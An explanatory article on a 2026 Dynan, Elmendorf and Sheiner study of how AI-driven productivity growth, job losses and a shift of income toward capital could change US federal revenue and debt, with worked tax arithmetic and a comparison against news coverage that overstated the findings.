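# The Harvard and Brookings warning on AI and tax revenue

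## What did the Harvard and Brookings economists warn about?

In July 2026 three American economists published *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), a study of how AI could change US federal finances over the next thirty years. They set out four possible economic futures, ranging from one in which everyone gains to one in which millions of people lose work permanently and owners of capital take all the extra income. For each future they estimated what would happen to federal debt if Congress left tax and spending laws alone, then discussed policies that lawmakers might want instead. In August news reports presented the research as a warning that AI would cut tax receipts, raise unemployment and deepen inequality, and that governments should prepare. But the economists' estimates put federal debt below the official projection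 in all four futures.

### The authors and the documents

Karen Dynan is a professor of the practice in Harvard's economics department and Kennedy School of Government, and was chief economist of the US Treasury from 2014 to 2017. Douglas Elmendorf, a professor of public policy at the Kennedy School, ran the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) from 2009 to 2015. The CBO estimates the cost of proposed laws for Congress and projects federal debt, and the study relies on its projections throughout. Louise Sheiner is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and policy director of its Hutchins Center on Fiscal and Monetary Policy.

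Two of the three economists had recently taken a gloomy view of the budget. In *The Role of Policy Analysts in Addressing the US Fiscal Challenge*, Elmendorf (2025) described federal debt as almost surely unsustainable unless policy changes significantly. In *Whither the federal budget?*, a summary of a panel discussion, Dynan, Smetters and Zentner (2026) expected the deficit to stay extraordinarily large even if AI raised growth substantially, and thought faster growth would probably also increase spending on benefits. Elmendorf told The Center Square, an American news service, that the three were surprised to find so much speculation about AI's economic effects and so little work on how taxes and spending might respond.

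Dynan and colleagues first presented the study on June 26, 2026, at "The Forces Shaping America's Fiscal Future", a conference organized by the University of Utah's Eccles Institute with the Hutchins Center and the Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center. In July the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates economists' drafts for discussion, issued it as a working paper. TaxProf Blog had posted the abstract by July 14 in *Dynan, Elmendorf, and Sheiner on Ai and Fiscal Policy* (2026), and Elmendorf gave his interview to The Center Square the same month.

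Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner later summarized the working paper in five conclusions for a wider readership. Their column, *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, appeared on VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research for people who work on policy. The magazine World Commerce Review later reprinted it. Dynan also explained the scenarios in *How AI Might Impact the Economy*, from Harvard's graduate school, Harvard Griffin GSAS.

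The alarming version appeared in Russia on August 13. *Гарвард предупреждает* (2026), from the technology news site CNews, carried a headline that translates as "Harvard warns: AI will bring down tax receipts and sharpen social inequality". It attributed the findings to scholars from Harvard and Brookings, listed the CBO among its keywords and credited Bloomberg for the story, all of which fits the study by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner. *Ученые из США предупредили о фискальных рисках развития ИИ* (2026), published the same day by the business daily Vedomosti, has a less certain link to the study because its headline ("US scholars warned of the fiscal risks of AI development") and subheading name no institution. But the CNews report opens with nearly the same words, so the two reports probably share a source.

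The research continued to circulate in Washington through the autumn. Brookings' *The forces affecting America's fiscal future* (2026), an overview online by mid-November, covered new work on AI alongside research on demographics, health care, energy, defense and taxes. Its title was almost the same as that of the June conference.

### The terms and the baseline

Economists usually judge a government's debt relative to the size of the economy. The debt-to-GDP ratio is federal debt held by the public divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year. The ratio can fall even while debt rises, as long as the economy grows faster. For example, a government that owes $30 trillion in an economy producing $30 trillion a year has a ratio of 100 percent. If debt then grows to $33 trillion and GDP grows to $36 trillion, the ratio falls to about 92 percent.

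Dynan and colleagues measure each of their scenarios against a baseline, the CBO's projection of the budget if current law stays in place. In the February 2026 version they used, debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. When they write that AI "reduces" debt by some number of percentage points, they mean that the 2056 ratio is that much lower than 175 percent, which can still be much higher than today's.

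The baseline also changes from year to year. *The Fiscal Outlook* (2026) reports that the projected ratio for 2055 rose from 156 percent to about 172 percent between one year's estimates and the next. Policy changes explain much of the increase. The 2025 tax and spending law added more to deficits than the CBO expected new tariffs to subtract, even before the Supreme Court ruled some of those tariffs unconstitutional. The AI scenarios shift the ratio by 39 or 49 points over three decades, which is more than this one-year change of about 16 points but of a similar order of magnitude, so all of these figures should be treated as rough.

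Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital. It rises when a company produces more with the same staff and machines. The CBO expects TFP in the nonfarm business sector, about three quarters of the economy, to grow by an average of 1.1 percent a year over the next thirty years. The agency assumes that AI will contribute 0.1 percentage point of that growth a year over the coming decade, or about 1 percent more output from the same inputs after ten years. It has published no estimate of AI's contribution after that.

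The baseline already includes some effect from AI. Three of the scenarios add another half a percentage point to annual TFP growth, and the fourth adds a full point. These additions are five and ten times the AI boost that the CBO assumes for the coming decade. Elmendorf told The Center Square that he would assume a bigger boost than his former agency does, but he doubted that anyone could know the real number.

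The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay, and the capital share is the part that owners receive as profits, interest and rent. The split affects federal revenue because the government taxes capital income more lightly than labor income. The authors roughly estimate that the tax rate on capital income generated by AI would be more than 40 percent below the rate high-income households pay on their overall income.

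### Four scenarios, five conclusions

The economists chose outcomes that scholars and commentators were already discussing. In the first scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth, and all incomes rise in proportion. In the second, growth is the same but all the extra income goes to the top quintile, the fifth of households with the highest incomes. In the third, workers also lose jobs and struggle to find new ones, so the unemployment rate ends up one percentage point higher and the labor force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) one point lower. In the fourth and most drastic scenario, AI adds a full point a year to TFP growth, unemployment rises by two points, participation falls by four, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top quintile.

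Debt in 2056 is 39 percentage points of GDP below the baseline in the first scenario and 49 points below it in the other three. Dynan told Harvard Griffin GSAS that debt would be roughly 135 percent of GDP in the first scenario and about 125 percent in the others, compared with about 100 percent now.

From these calculations Dynan and colleagues drew the five conclusions of their column:

1. Faster productivity growth would improve the budget under current law, but much of the improvement depends on federal spending lagging behind the economy in a way that past Congresses have not allowed.
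2. A shift of income toward the top would improve the budget further, because richer households pay higher average tax rates, and it could also bring demands for more redistribution.
3. Job losses might not change the budget by themselves, provided that other labor makes up the lost work, yet they would harm the people affected and put pressure on government to help.
4. If all the extra income went to owners of capital, the budget would gain less than if workers shared in it.
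5. Since the effects could be disruptive and nobody can foresee them well, policymakers should consider starting small programs now as a form of insurance.

### The headlines beside the study

The claim about tax receipts is the furthest from the study. The authors do not calculate a fall in federal receipts in any of their four scenarios, because the extra income always brings in some extra tax. Where everyone shares in the gains, receipts even grow slightly faster than the economy. The scenario closest to the headline is the one in which capital takes all the gains. The authors assume that the government would then collect 15 percent of the additional income, while the average American household pays 20.6 percent of its income in federal taxes. Because the additional income is taxed at a below-average rate, receipts would probably shrink as a share of national income while growing in dollars.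 That might worry a finance minister, but it is far from AI "bringing down" tax revenue. The text under the CNews headline is more careful and mentions only a risk that receipts will decline.

Unemployment and inequality are assumptions in the study. The authors chose the two extra points of unemployment in the drastic scenario and assigned all the additional income to the top quintile to see how the budget would be affected. CNews reported both assumptions as the scholars' conclusions. Dynan began her Harvard interview by stressing that the scenarios "aren't predictions", and the working paper includes the same disclaimer on its first page.

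The economists calculate that federal revenue rises when wages and profits shift toward the top, but falls when income shifts from wages to profits. This is another reason the headline's pairing of falling receipts with rising inequality is odd. News accounts that mention only "inequality" conflate the two shifts.

The economists still treat job losses as serious. Even the milder of their two job-loss scenarios affects about 3 million people at any given time, and they devote pages to evidence that laid-off workers lose earnings for years and suffer worse health. Those harms don't show up in the debt figures because the economists assume that the lost work is made up by longer hours or better skills among those who keep their jobs or, in the drastic scenario, by more capital investment. They also mention, but do not estimate, a version of the milder scenario in which nothing replaces the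 lost labor, so GDP is lower and debt falls by less.

CNews also reported that governments face higher spending on support and retraining. The study does warn of this, but its debt figures exclude such spending by design, since all four estimates assume no new action by Congress. Elmendorf told The Center Square that faster growth can improve the budget if nobody acts on the disruption, but that he neither expects nor would recommend that. A longer-lasting unemployment benefit, a larger health program or a tax cut would each reduce the 39- or 49-point improvement. The improvement is best read as room in the budget that lawmakers could use up, and the economists expect them to face considerable pressure to do so.

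The call to act early is the part of the news coverage closest to what the economists wrote, but the reports exaggerated its scope. Dynan and colleagues discuss modest first steps by the US government, such as limited help for laid-off workers, and weigh them against the case for waiting until the effects are clearer. CNews reported a call for governments around the world to reform their fiscal policy ahead of structural shocks.

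### What the authors left out

The largest omission is how likely each scenario is. The authors considered it "exceedingly difficult" to attach probabilities and did not try. Without them, nobody can average the four results into an expected effect of AI on the debt. The four scenarios are also only some of many possible cases, so lower debt in all four is not a forecast of lower debt.

The study covers only the US federal government. It leaves out state and local budgets, other countries, and any effects on international trade and capital flows. The economists think many of the same issues arise elsewhere, but their numbers depend on how Social Security adjusts pensions, how the CBO projects spending, and how the US taxes wages and profits. The 39-point figure therefore can't be applied to Russia or Germany. The study also excludes AI's immediate effects, its regulation, and its consequences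 for the environment and national security.

The economists name three milder outcomes that they chose not to model. First, AI might raise productivity most for people outside the top quintile, which would narrow inequality. Second, it might raise workers' pay so much that many choose more leisure, in which case less work gets done but few people ask the government for help. Third, AI might change little. Public resistance could slow its spread; they cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Other sources of productivity growth could also weaken as AI's contribution arrives; they cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, through one major technology after another. If AI's effects were that small,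 it would pose few new problems for fiscal policy, and it would do little to keep federal debt from climbing toward the baseline's 175 percent of GDP.

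## Why does so much tax revenue depend on wages?

The fear that AI will "bring down" US tax receipts arises because so much federal revenue comes from taxes on pay. In the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied 86 percent of federal revenue, and most of that money came from people's pay. If companies replaced workers with software, some of that pay would become company profit. The government taxes profit too, but it usually gets less from a dollar of profit than from a dollar of pay.

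### What the federal government collects

Federal receipts reached a record $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026. Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee break the total down as follows, using Treasury data:

| Source of revenue | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,846 | 52.7% |
| Payroll taxes (social insurance and retirement) | 1,812 | 33.5% |
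| Corporate income taxes | 381 | 7.1% |
| Customs duties | 173 | 3.2% |
| Everything else | 191 | 3.5% |

Customs duties and corporate tax, two of the smaller entries, were both down from the year before. The government refunded $145 billion in tariffs after the Supreme Court ruled against many of them, according to *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg (2026). Without the refunds, customs duties would have been nearer 6 percent of receipts. Corporate tax was $530 billion in fiscal 2024 and $452 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Receipts by Source*, and the 2026 figure is 28 percent below the 2024 one.

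The individual income tax has been the largest source of federal revenue since 1944, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What are the sources of revenue for the federal government?* This is partly because wages make up more than half of national income and employers can withhold the tax before workers are paid. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* notes that economists also tend to favor taxing labor because workers are less likely than capital to move abroad. Payroll taxes also have a political defense. Dynan and colleagues point out that Americans see Social Security and Medicare as benefits they have earned through work, and that paying for them out of general revenue would weaken that link.

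### How much of it comes from labor

Estimates of the share of tax revenue that comes from labor range from about two-thirds to 84 percent. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, gives the highest figure. It adds individual income taxes to payroll taxes for 2024 and describes both as collected from labor income. Treasury figures for fiscal 2024 give the same 84 percent, but the description is too broad. As Michel explains in *Cato Tax Bootcamp*, the individual income tax also covers capital gains, dividends and the profits of "pass-through" businesses, whose owners report the profits on their own tax returns.

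In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) attribute about one-fifth of individual income tax revenue to business and investment income, which leaves roughly three-quarters of federal revenue coming from labor. The same adjustment to the fiscal 2026 figures gives 76 percent. But their three-quarters still includes tax on retirement income, and retirees keep receiving pensions and paying tax on them whether or not AI has taken over their old jobs.

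A narrower measure is the tax that employers withhold from paychecks. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) reports $2,228 billion in withheld income and payroll taxes from October 2025 through April 2026, or 67 percent of the $3,320 billion in total receipts. This measure is also rough, because it leaves out most of what self-employed people pay on their earnings and includes money that the government later refunds to workers who had too much withheld.

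The range of two-thirds to three-quarters is more useful than 84 percent for judging how AI could affect tax revenue, because the 84 percent figure attributes to labor some income tax that would grow if profits and share prices rose.

### Why a dollar of profit usually yields less tax

Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* lists the top federal rates: 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. The gap is less simple than these rates suggest, because corporate profit can be taxed twice. Suppose a company earns $100 and its shareholders are in the top bracket. The company pays $21 in corporate tax. If the other $79 reaches the shareholders as a long-term capital gain, they owe 23.8 percent of it, about $19, which brings the total tax to about $40. On $100 of salary taxed at the top rate, the government would collect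 $37 in income tax and about $3 in Medicare tax, also about $40 in total.

Statutory rates alone can't explain the gap. Capital is taxed less mostly because much of its income is never fully subject to both taxes.

The first reason is that shareholders owe no tax on a rise in value until they sell, whereas salaried workers can't defer the tax on their pay. An investor who puts $100 into shares that gain 7 percent a year and sells after thirty years would receive $761, owe $157 in tax on the gain at 23.8 percent, and keep $604. If the same rate were due on each year's gain, the investor would end up with only $475. Deferral cuts the effective tax on each year's return to about 12 percent.

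Some gains escape income tax. When an owner dies, the tax code resets the purchase price of the shares to their value on that date, a rule called stepped-up basis. If the investor in the example died holding the shares, an heir could immediately sell them for $761 and owe no capital gains tax on the $661 of growth. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments own many other shares, and the law shelters their gains from tax. When an endowment owns the company, the government may get the $21 of corporate tax and little else. That case is also the simplest way to understand Price and Suresh's estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor.

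Investment write-offs reduce even corporate tax revenue. Suppose a company buys a $100 server and deducts the full price from its taxable profit that year. It saves $21 in tax, then later pays 21 percent of what the server earns. In effect, the government pays 21 percent of the price and receives 21 percent of the returns. If the server earns just enough to cover the cost of financing it, the corporate tax raises nothing on balance. Dynan and colleagues cite a CBO estimate that the overall tax rate on investments earning that return will be only about 6 percent for new equipment and about 21 percent for new buildings.

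This matters for AI because the industry spends heavily on equipment. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor whom Transformer interviewed, observes that companies that keep reinvesting have little taxable income because deductions for the new investment offset their profits. Some of this only delays the tax, since a company that deducts the full cost now has nothing left to deduct later. The deductions also don't exempt returns well above the cost of finance from tax, so a company with a dominant AI product and very high profits would face a higher effective rate than one earning an ordinary return on its data centers.

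The tax on pay also varies. The Tax Foundation lists the main payroll tax rates for 2026 as 12.4 percent for Social Security, on the first $184,500 of wages, and 2.9 percent for Medicare, on all wages. Employers and employees split these taxes. A $60,000 job therefore generates $9,180 in payroll tax, or 15.3 percent of pay. At $500,000, the two taxes come to about 7.5 percent, but income tax rises steeply enough that high earners still pay a higher overall rate. The average federal tax rate in 2022, the latest year with an estimate, was 25.9 percent for the top quintile and 20.6 percent for all households.

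The budget effect of losing a job therefore depends on how much the job pays. Price and Suresh warn that replacing highly paid office workers would have an outsize effect on revenue. Dynan and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which AI mostly displaces low-wage workers. Those workers' average income tax rate might be close to the rate on capital income, or even below it. The government would still lose payroll tax, but the total revenue loss would be much smaller than an estimate based on the top rates.

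### The arithmetic of a falling labor share

A short formula puts these pieces together:

R = Y[tL·s + tK(1−s)]

R is tax revenue, Y is total income in the economy, s is the labor share of that income, and 1−s is the capital share. tL is the average tax rate on labor income, and tK is the average tax rate on capital income. The expression in brackets is the average tax rate on all income, and it gets closer to tL as the labor share rises.

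A tax rate on labor income (tL) of 26 percent is close to the top quintile's average rate, and a tax rate on capital income (tK) of 15 percent is what Dynan and colleagues assume for capital income from AI. At these rates, if the labor share is 60 percent, the government collects 0.26 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40, or 21.6 percent of income. If the labor share falls to 50 percent, it collects 0.26 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50, or 20.5 percent. To bring in the same number of dollars as before, total income must grow by 21.6 ÷ 20.5 − 1, or about 5.4 percent.

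The result depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If capital were taxed at 20 percent instead of 15, the economy would need to grow by only 2.6 percent to keep tax revenue from falling. With capital taxed at 15 percent and labor at 20.6 percent, the average for all households, it would need to grow by 3.1 percent. If both kinds of income were taxed at the same rate, the labor share would not affect revenue.

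Growth of 5.4 percent is not much if the shift is slow. An economy growing by 2 percent a year reaches it in under three years, and spread over a decade it takes only about half a percent a year. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, reaches a similar view with its own simple model. Starting from a labor share of 57 percent, ITIF finds that the share would have to drop to about 52 percent in a single year for revenue to fall. Even then, a second year of growth would bring revenue back above its starting point. By ITIF's count, labor's share has declined by an average of 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years.

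That is a good argument against expecting receipts to collapse if the change is gradual. It is a weaker argument that the tax base is safe, because it compares revenue with its old level in dollars, while pensions, health care and public salaries tend to get more expensive as an economy grows. In the example, the government's revenue is permanently lower than it would have been with a stable labor share, by 1.1 percent of income. In an economy with $30 trillion of income, that is $330 billion a year, nearly as much as the federal government raised from corporate income tax in fiscal 2026.

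The formula also doesn't specify how the labor share falls, which matters more for receipts than how far it falls. With $60 of pay and $40 of capital income, receipts are $21.60. If AI adds $20 of new profit and nobody's pay changes, the labor share drops to 50 percent and receipts rise to $24.60. If companies instead turn $10 of pay into $10 of profit, the labor share also drops to 50 percent, but receipts fall to $20.50. At these rates, each dollar of lost pay must be replaced by about $1.73 of additional capital income to keep receipts the same.

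Dynan and colleagues' most drastic scenario, in which owners of capital take all the new income, resembles the first case. They acknowledge that displaced workers' pay would also move to capital and be taxed at a different rate, but suggest the effect might be small and leave it out of their estimate. Leaving it out is easier to defend if the displaced workers had low wages than if they were lawyers and programmers.

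### States, Britain and other rich countries

Other governments rely less on wages than the US federal government does, though the usual comparison exaggerates the difference. Transformer reports that income tax and national insurance, the British payroll tax, supplied 42 percent of UK tax revenue in 2024/25, and compares this with 84 percent for the United States. The American figure covers only federal taxes. Michel puts all US taxes in 2023 at about $7.2 trillion, including about $4.7 trillion in federal taxes. If individual and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of the federal part, they made up about 55 percent of the national total, before adding state income taxes. The United States still relies more on these taxes than Britain does, but well under twice as much.

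Much of the remaining difference comes from taxes on spending. Britain, like many other advanced economies, has a value-added tax (VAT), which businesses collect at each stage of production and consumers ultimately pay. The US federal government has no equivalent, and Korinek and Lockwood note that consumption taxes play only a minor role at the federal level, while sales taxes are important to the states. A tax on spending still raises money when profits replace wages, as long as someone spends the profits.

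This protection is only partial. Most households buy things with their wages, so people who lose their jobs also pay less VAT or sales tax. The owners who gain tend to save more of their income. Bogenschneider expects property tax revenue to fall too, arguing that only humans pay it, but companies also pay it on their buildings and, in many states, their equipment. A town with a new data center could even collect more property tax.

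Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most countries in the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies, tax labor considerably more heavily than capital, as the United States does. For most OECD countries, the larger danger may be that profits from AI go abroad. They add that a government may be unable to tax these profits at all if they go mainly to AI companies with headquarters elsewhere. Gains that reach consumers as cheaper or free services also create no income to tax.

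In the earlier example, receipts fell from $21.60 to $20.50 when $10 of pay became $10 of domestic profit. If the whole $10 goes to a foreign company beyond the tax authorities' reach, receipts fall to $19, a loss of 12 percent. Ieong and colleagues simulate an average OECD country under six sets of assumptions and find that cumulative revenue over ten years ranges from roughly unchanged to 15 percent lower. The results are not predictions, and Ieong and colleagues expect large differences between countries. The United States has an advantage because many of the leading AI companies are American, although Price and Suresh note that companies can avoid US tax by moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries.

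American states vary widely in how much they depend on wages. Texas and Florida, for example, have no personal income tax, so job losses would reach their budgets mainly through weaker sales. But states have much less room than the federal government to absorb any loss of revenue. Dynan and colleagues note that state and local fiscal rules keep operating budgets close to balance and tie borrowing roughly to capital investment. States therefore can't keep borrowing to cover running costs such as teachers' pay, though they can borrow for projects such as bridges.

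The federal government borrowed about 27 cents of every dollar it spent in fiscal 2026, and it could cover a drop in receipts by borrowing more. A state facing the same drop would have to draw on reserves, raise taxes or cut services, possibly just as more residents needed help. So the first budget cuts from a sudden loss of jobs would probably come in the states, even though the federal government relies on wages more than most state governments do.

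## What does faster growth do to the federal budget if everyone shares in it?

AI threatens tax revenue mainly by lowering labor's share of income, but in Dynan and colleagues' first scenario that share stays constant. Productivity rises, wages and profits grow in the same proportion, and nobody loses a job. Federal debt in 2056 is then 39 percentage points of GDP lower than the CBO projects. Very little of that improvement comes from taxes. Most of it comes from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, which the economists doubt Congress would allow for thirty years.

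### From productivity to GDP

The scenario changes one number in the CBO's projection, raising annual TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector from 1.1 percent to 1.6 percent. Since that sector is about three quarters of the economy, the extra half point directly adds 0.38 points to annual GDP growth. That alone would make GDP about 12 percent larger after thirty years. The economists project 16 percent, mainly because higher productivity also leads companies to invest more. GDP is 5 percent above the baseline after one decade and 10 percent after two.

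*CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025) explains that the agency arrives at such numbers using a standard growth model, in which output depends on the labor force, the services of buildings and equipment, and TFP. To project long-run TFP growth, the agency takes a weighted average of growth over the past 25 years, then adds the effects of any change that departs markedly from that period. Forecasters therefore have to add a large AI boost separately.

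In this scenario, everyone's income rises by the same percentage, so relative inequality stays the same but the gap in dollars widens. With a gain of 16 percent, a household that would have earned $50,000 gets another $8,000, and one that would have earned $500,000 gets another $80,000.

Dynan and colleagues based their estimate on the Congressional Budget Office's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*, a May 2025 analysis that includes the same half-point increase in TFP growth. They applied its percentage changes to the 2026 baseline. For instance, if Social Security spending relative to GDP was a certain percentage lower in 2045 in the CBO's faster-growth case, they lowered the baseline figure for 2046 by that percentage. Their result therefore relies on most of the CBO's assumptions, with one important exception for annually appropriated spending.

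### Four channels to the debt

A standard approximation shows how growth affects the debt ratio from one year to the next:

change in debt ratio ≈ p + (r − g) × d

Here p is the primary deficit (spending other than interest, minus revenue) as a share of GDP, r is the average interest rate on federal debt, g is the growth rate of GDP, and d is federal debt as a share of GDP. Both r and g include inflation. In *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, Auerbach and Gale (2026) give baseline values for 2056 of a primary deficit of 2.2 percent of GDP, an interest rate 0.63 percentage points above the growth rate, and debt of 175 percent of GDP. At those values, the debt ratio would be rising by about 3.3 percentage points a year, including 1.1 points because the interest rate exceeds the growth rate.

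Faster productivity growth changes everything on the right-hand side. It affects the primary deficit through revenue and through noninterest spending, it raises g, and it also raises r. Dynan and colleagues divide the 39 points as follows:

| Channel | Change in the 2056 debt ratio |
|---|---|
| Noninterest spending grows more slowly than GDP | −30 points |
| Revenue grows slightly faster than GDP | −2 points |
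| Existing debt shrinks relative to GDP, minus the cost of higher interest rates | −7 points |
| Total | −39 points |

The revenue effect comes from the design of the income tax. Tax brackets rise only with inflation, and some thresholds don't rise at all, so more income falls into higher brackets as real incomes grow. This effect, called bracket creep, is already part of the baseline, where revenue rises from 17.5 percent of GDP in 2026 to 18.8 percent in 2056. The extra growth from AI adds just 0.14 percent of GDP to revenue by 2056. Because that gain builds up from zero, it averages about 0.07 percent of GDP a year, or 2 points over the thirty years.

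The change is far larger in dollars. With GDP up 16 percent and the tax share up slightly, federal receipts in 2056 would be about 17 percent above the baseline. But if spending also grew 16 percent, it would use up nearly all the extra revenue, and the deficit would be almost the same share of GDP as in the baseline.

The last two channels largely offset each other. Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP, covers its noninterest spending with taxes, and pays 4 percent interest in an economy growing by 4 percent. Its debt ratio stays at 100 percent. If growth rises to 4.5 percent and the interest rate doesn't change, the ratio falls to about 87 percent after thirty years. If the interest rate also rises to 4.5 percent, the ratio stays at 100 percent.

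The CBO expects something close to that second outcome, with interest rates rising by roughly as much as TFP growth. Similarly, when it lowered TFP growth by half a point, it lowered interest rates by the same amount, according to the American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's Long-Term Alternative Scenarios Report*. Faster growth still produces the 7-point gain because GDP grows faster from the start, while the government pays the higher rate only on new borrowing and on old bonds as it replaces them.

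### How much depends on interest rates

If interest rates did not rise at all, debt in 2056 would be another 12 points lower, for a total reduction of 51 points. Dynan and colleagues think AI could move rates either way. Foreign investors might send money to the United States to share in the growth, which would hold rates down. A long boom in building data centers and power plants would push rates up, since companies would compete with the government for the same savings.

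Household saving could also rise or fall. People may spend more now because they expect higher incomes or because their stocks have already risen. That would reduce saving and raise interest rates, but higher rates would also encourage people to save more.

The economists give no figure for a larger rise in rates, but the CBO's 2025 projections allow a comparison. Auerbach and Gale report that the agency tested an interest rate that started 0.05 percentage points above its baseline and rose another 0.05 points relative to it each year, ending about a point and a half higher. That added 48 points to the 2055 debt ratio, while faster TFP growth subtracted 43 points in the same projections. A gradual rise in rates of that size, from whatever cause, would therefore cancel the whole benefit of the faster growth.

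### Why federal spending falls behind

The 30 points from noninterest spending amount to an average saving of about 1 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion in today's economy. The saving comes partly from existing law and partly from the way the CBO makes projections, not from any new cuts passed by Congress.

Social Security is the clearest example of a law that ties federal spending to wages. It links a worker's first benefit to average wages so that each generation of retirees replaces a similar share of its earnings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefits and Price Indexing* (2024). After that, the benefit rises only with prices. Workers who retire after AI has raised wages therefore get larger benefits, but people who have already retired do not.

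Suppose someone retires on a benefit equal to 40 percent of the average wage, and the benefit then rises only with prices. If wages grow 1 percent a year faster than prices, after twenty years the benefit will still buy the same goods but will equal only about 33 percent of the average wage. If AI raises that wage growth to 1.5 percent, the benefit will buy just as much but equal about 30 percent of the average wage.

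The health programs lag for a different reason. The CBO normally assumes that Medicare spending per person grows with GDP per person, plus an allowance for health costs that rise faster. But in its alternative scenarios, it leaves Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years. GDP is 5 percent higher by then, so Medicare is smaller relative to the economy. The CBO treats Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, and the Children's Health Insurance Program similarly, but spending on them lags slightly more because higher incomes lift some families above the eligibility limits.

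For health insurance subsidies under the Affordable Care Act, food assistance, veterans' benefits and several smaller programs, the CBO assumes that faster growth has no effect on spending. Dynan and colleagues think this estimate, by contrast, is probably a little too high, because fewer people would qualify for food assistance and insurance subsidies in a richer country.

Discretionary spending is the money Congress appropriates each year. In 2022 about 45 percent of it went to defense, according to Brookings' *What is discretionary spending in the federal budget?*, and the rest paid for things like medical research, college grants, highways and airports. No formula links these budgets to the economy, so any projection thirty years ahead depends on a guess about what future Congresses will do.

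### Where the economists depart from the CBO

In its alternative scenarios, the CBO assumes that faster growth adds nothing to discretionary spending, even after thirty years. Dynan and colleagues found this an unconvincing picture of current policy, so they used the rule from the agency's main long-term projection. Under that rule, discretionary spending rises with inflation for ten years and then, after a five-year transition, keeps pace with GDP. Discretionary spending was 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025. By 2056 it would fall to 4.5 percent under the rule they used and 4.0 percent under the one in the CBO's alternative scenarios.

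That half a percent of GDP probably explains why their estimate is smaller than the CBO's 43 points. If the difference builds up evenly over the last twenty years, it averages a quarter of a percent of GDP a year and adds about 5 points to the debt. The match is approximate because the two estimates also use different baselines and end a year apart, but the departure clearly makes the economists' estimate more cautious than the CBO's.

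This assumption is still generous. Most of the decline to 4.5 percent is unrelated to AI, because the CBO's baseline already shows discretionary spending falling from 5.9 percent of GDP in 2026 to 4.8 percent in 2036 (House Budget Committee, 2026). The economists accept that drop and assume faster growth shrinks the share a little further.

### Would Congress let it happen?

Dynan and colleagues call the improvement "at least partly illusory" if lawmakers behave as they have in the past. Federal revenue, nondefense discretionary spending, and spending on benefit programs other than Social Security and the major health programs have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades. Defense spending has shown none for three decades. Congress has no rule that keeps these shares stable, but lawmakers have eventually cut taxes after bracket creep raised them and increased budgets that fell behind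 the economy.

Two of the three economists examined one half of this pattern, the stability of discretionary spending, in *The Federal Government's Discretionary Spending* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Gullo, 2026). The paper attributes the stability to underlying forces rather than explicit targets, and concludes that the budget outlook is worse than official projections suggest. One such force is pay. A government hospital has to compete with private hospitals for nurses, so its costs rise when wages rise elsewhere. In the shared-growth scenario, wages are about 5 percent above the baseline after ten years. An agency whose budget had risen only with inflation could afford about 5 percent fewer staff, in addition to any reduction already in the baseline.

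The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *What Are Discretionary Spending Caps and Do They Work?* finds that discretionary spending fell from 8.8 percent of GDP in 1991 to 6.3 percent in 2024, which seems to contradict the claim that it has no trend. The end of the Cold War explains most of the decline. Defense funding fell from 5.5 percent of GDP to 3.3 percent in the five years after 1991, just before the economists' three decades begin. Brookings' figures imply that nondefense spending barely changed, going from about 3.8 percent of GDP in 1973 to about 3.6 percent in the early 2020s. Congress allowed a large and lasting decline when a military threat disappeared, but there is little sign that it allows one merely because the economy has grown.

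In the 2023 edition of its alternative scenarios, the Congressional Budget Office estimated how much these habits could add to federal debt. Its baseline projected debt of 181 percent of GDP in 2053. Half a point of extra TFP growth lowered that by 44 points, to 137 percent. Holding revenue and discretionary spending at their averages for the previous thirty years, with no extra growth, raised the baseline figure by more than 69 points, to above 250 percent. This is a harsh test, because those averages include two wars and the pandemic, and put discretionary spending at 7.1 percent of GDP, well above its 2024 level.

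Auerbach and Gale make milder changes to the 2026 baseline. They assume that Congress extends the temporary tax cuts in the 2025 law, keeps defense spending level after inflation, and lets other discretionary spending grow with inflation and population for ten years. Debt then reaches 211 percent of GDP in 2056 instead of 175 percent. That 36-point increase is nearly as large as the reduction from AI in the shared-growth scenario. If the two effects simply added up, debt would reach about 172 percent, close to the official projection without an additional AI boost.

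However, the 39-point gain could still be real even if the baseline is too optimistic. If Congress would extend the tax cuts whether or not AI raises growth, debt would be higher in both cases and AI would still improve the budget by a similar amount. The gain shrinks only if lawmakers respond to the faster growth by spending more or taxing less.

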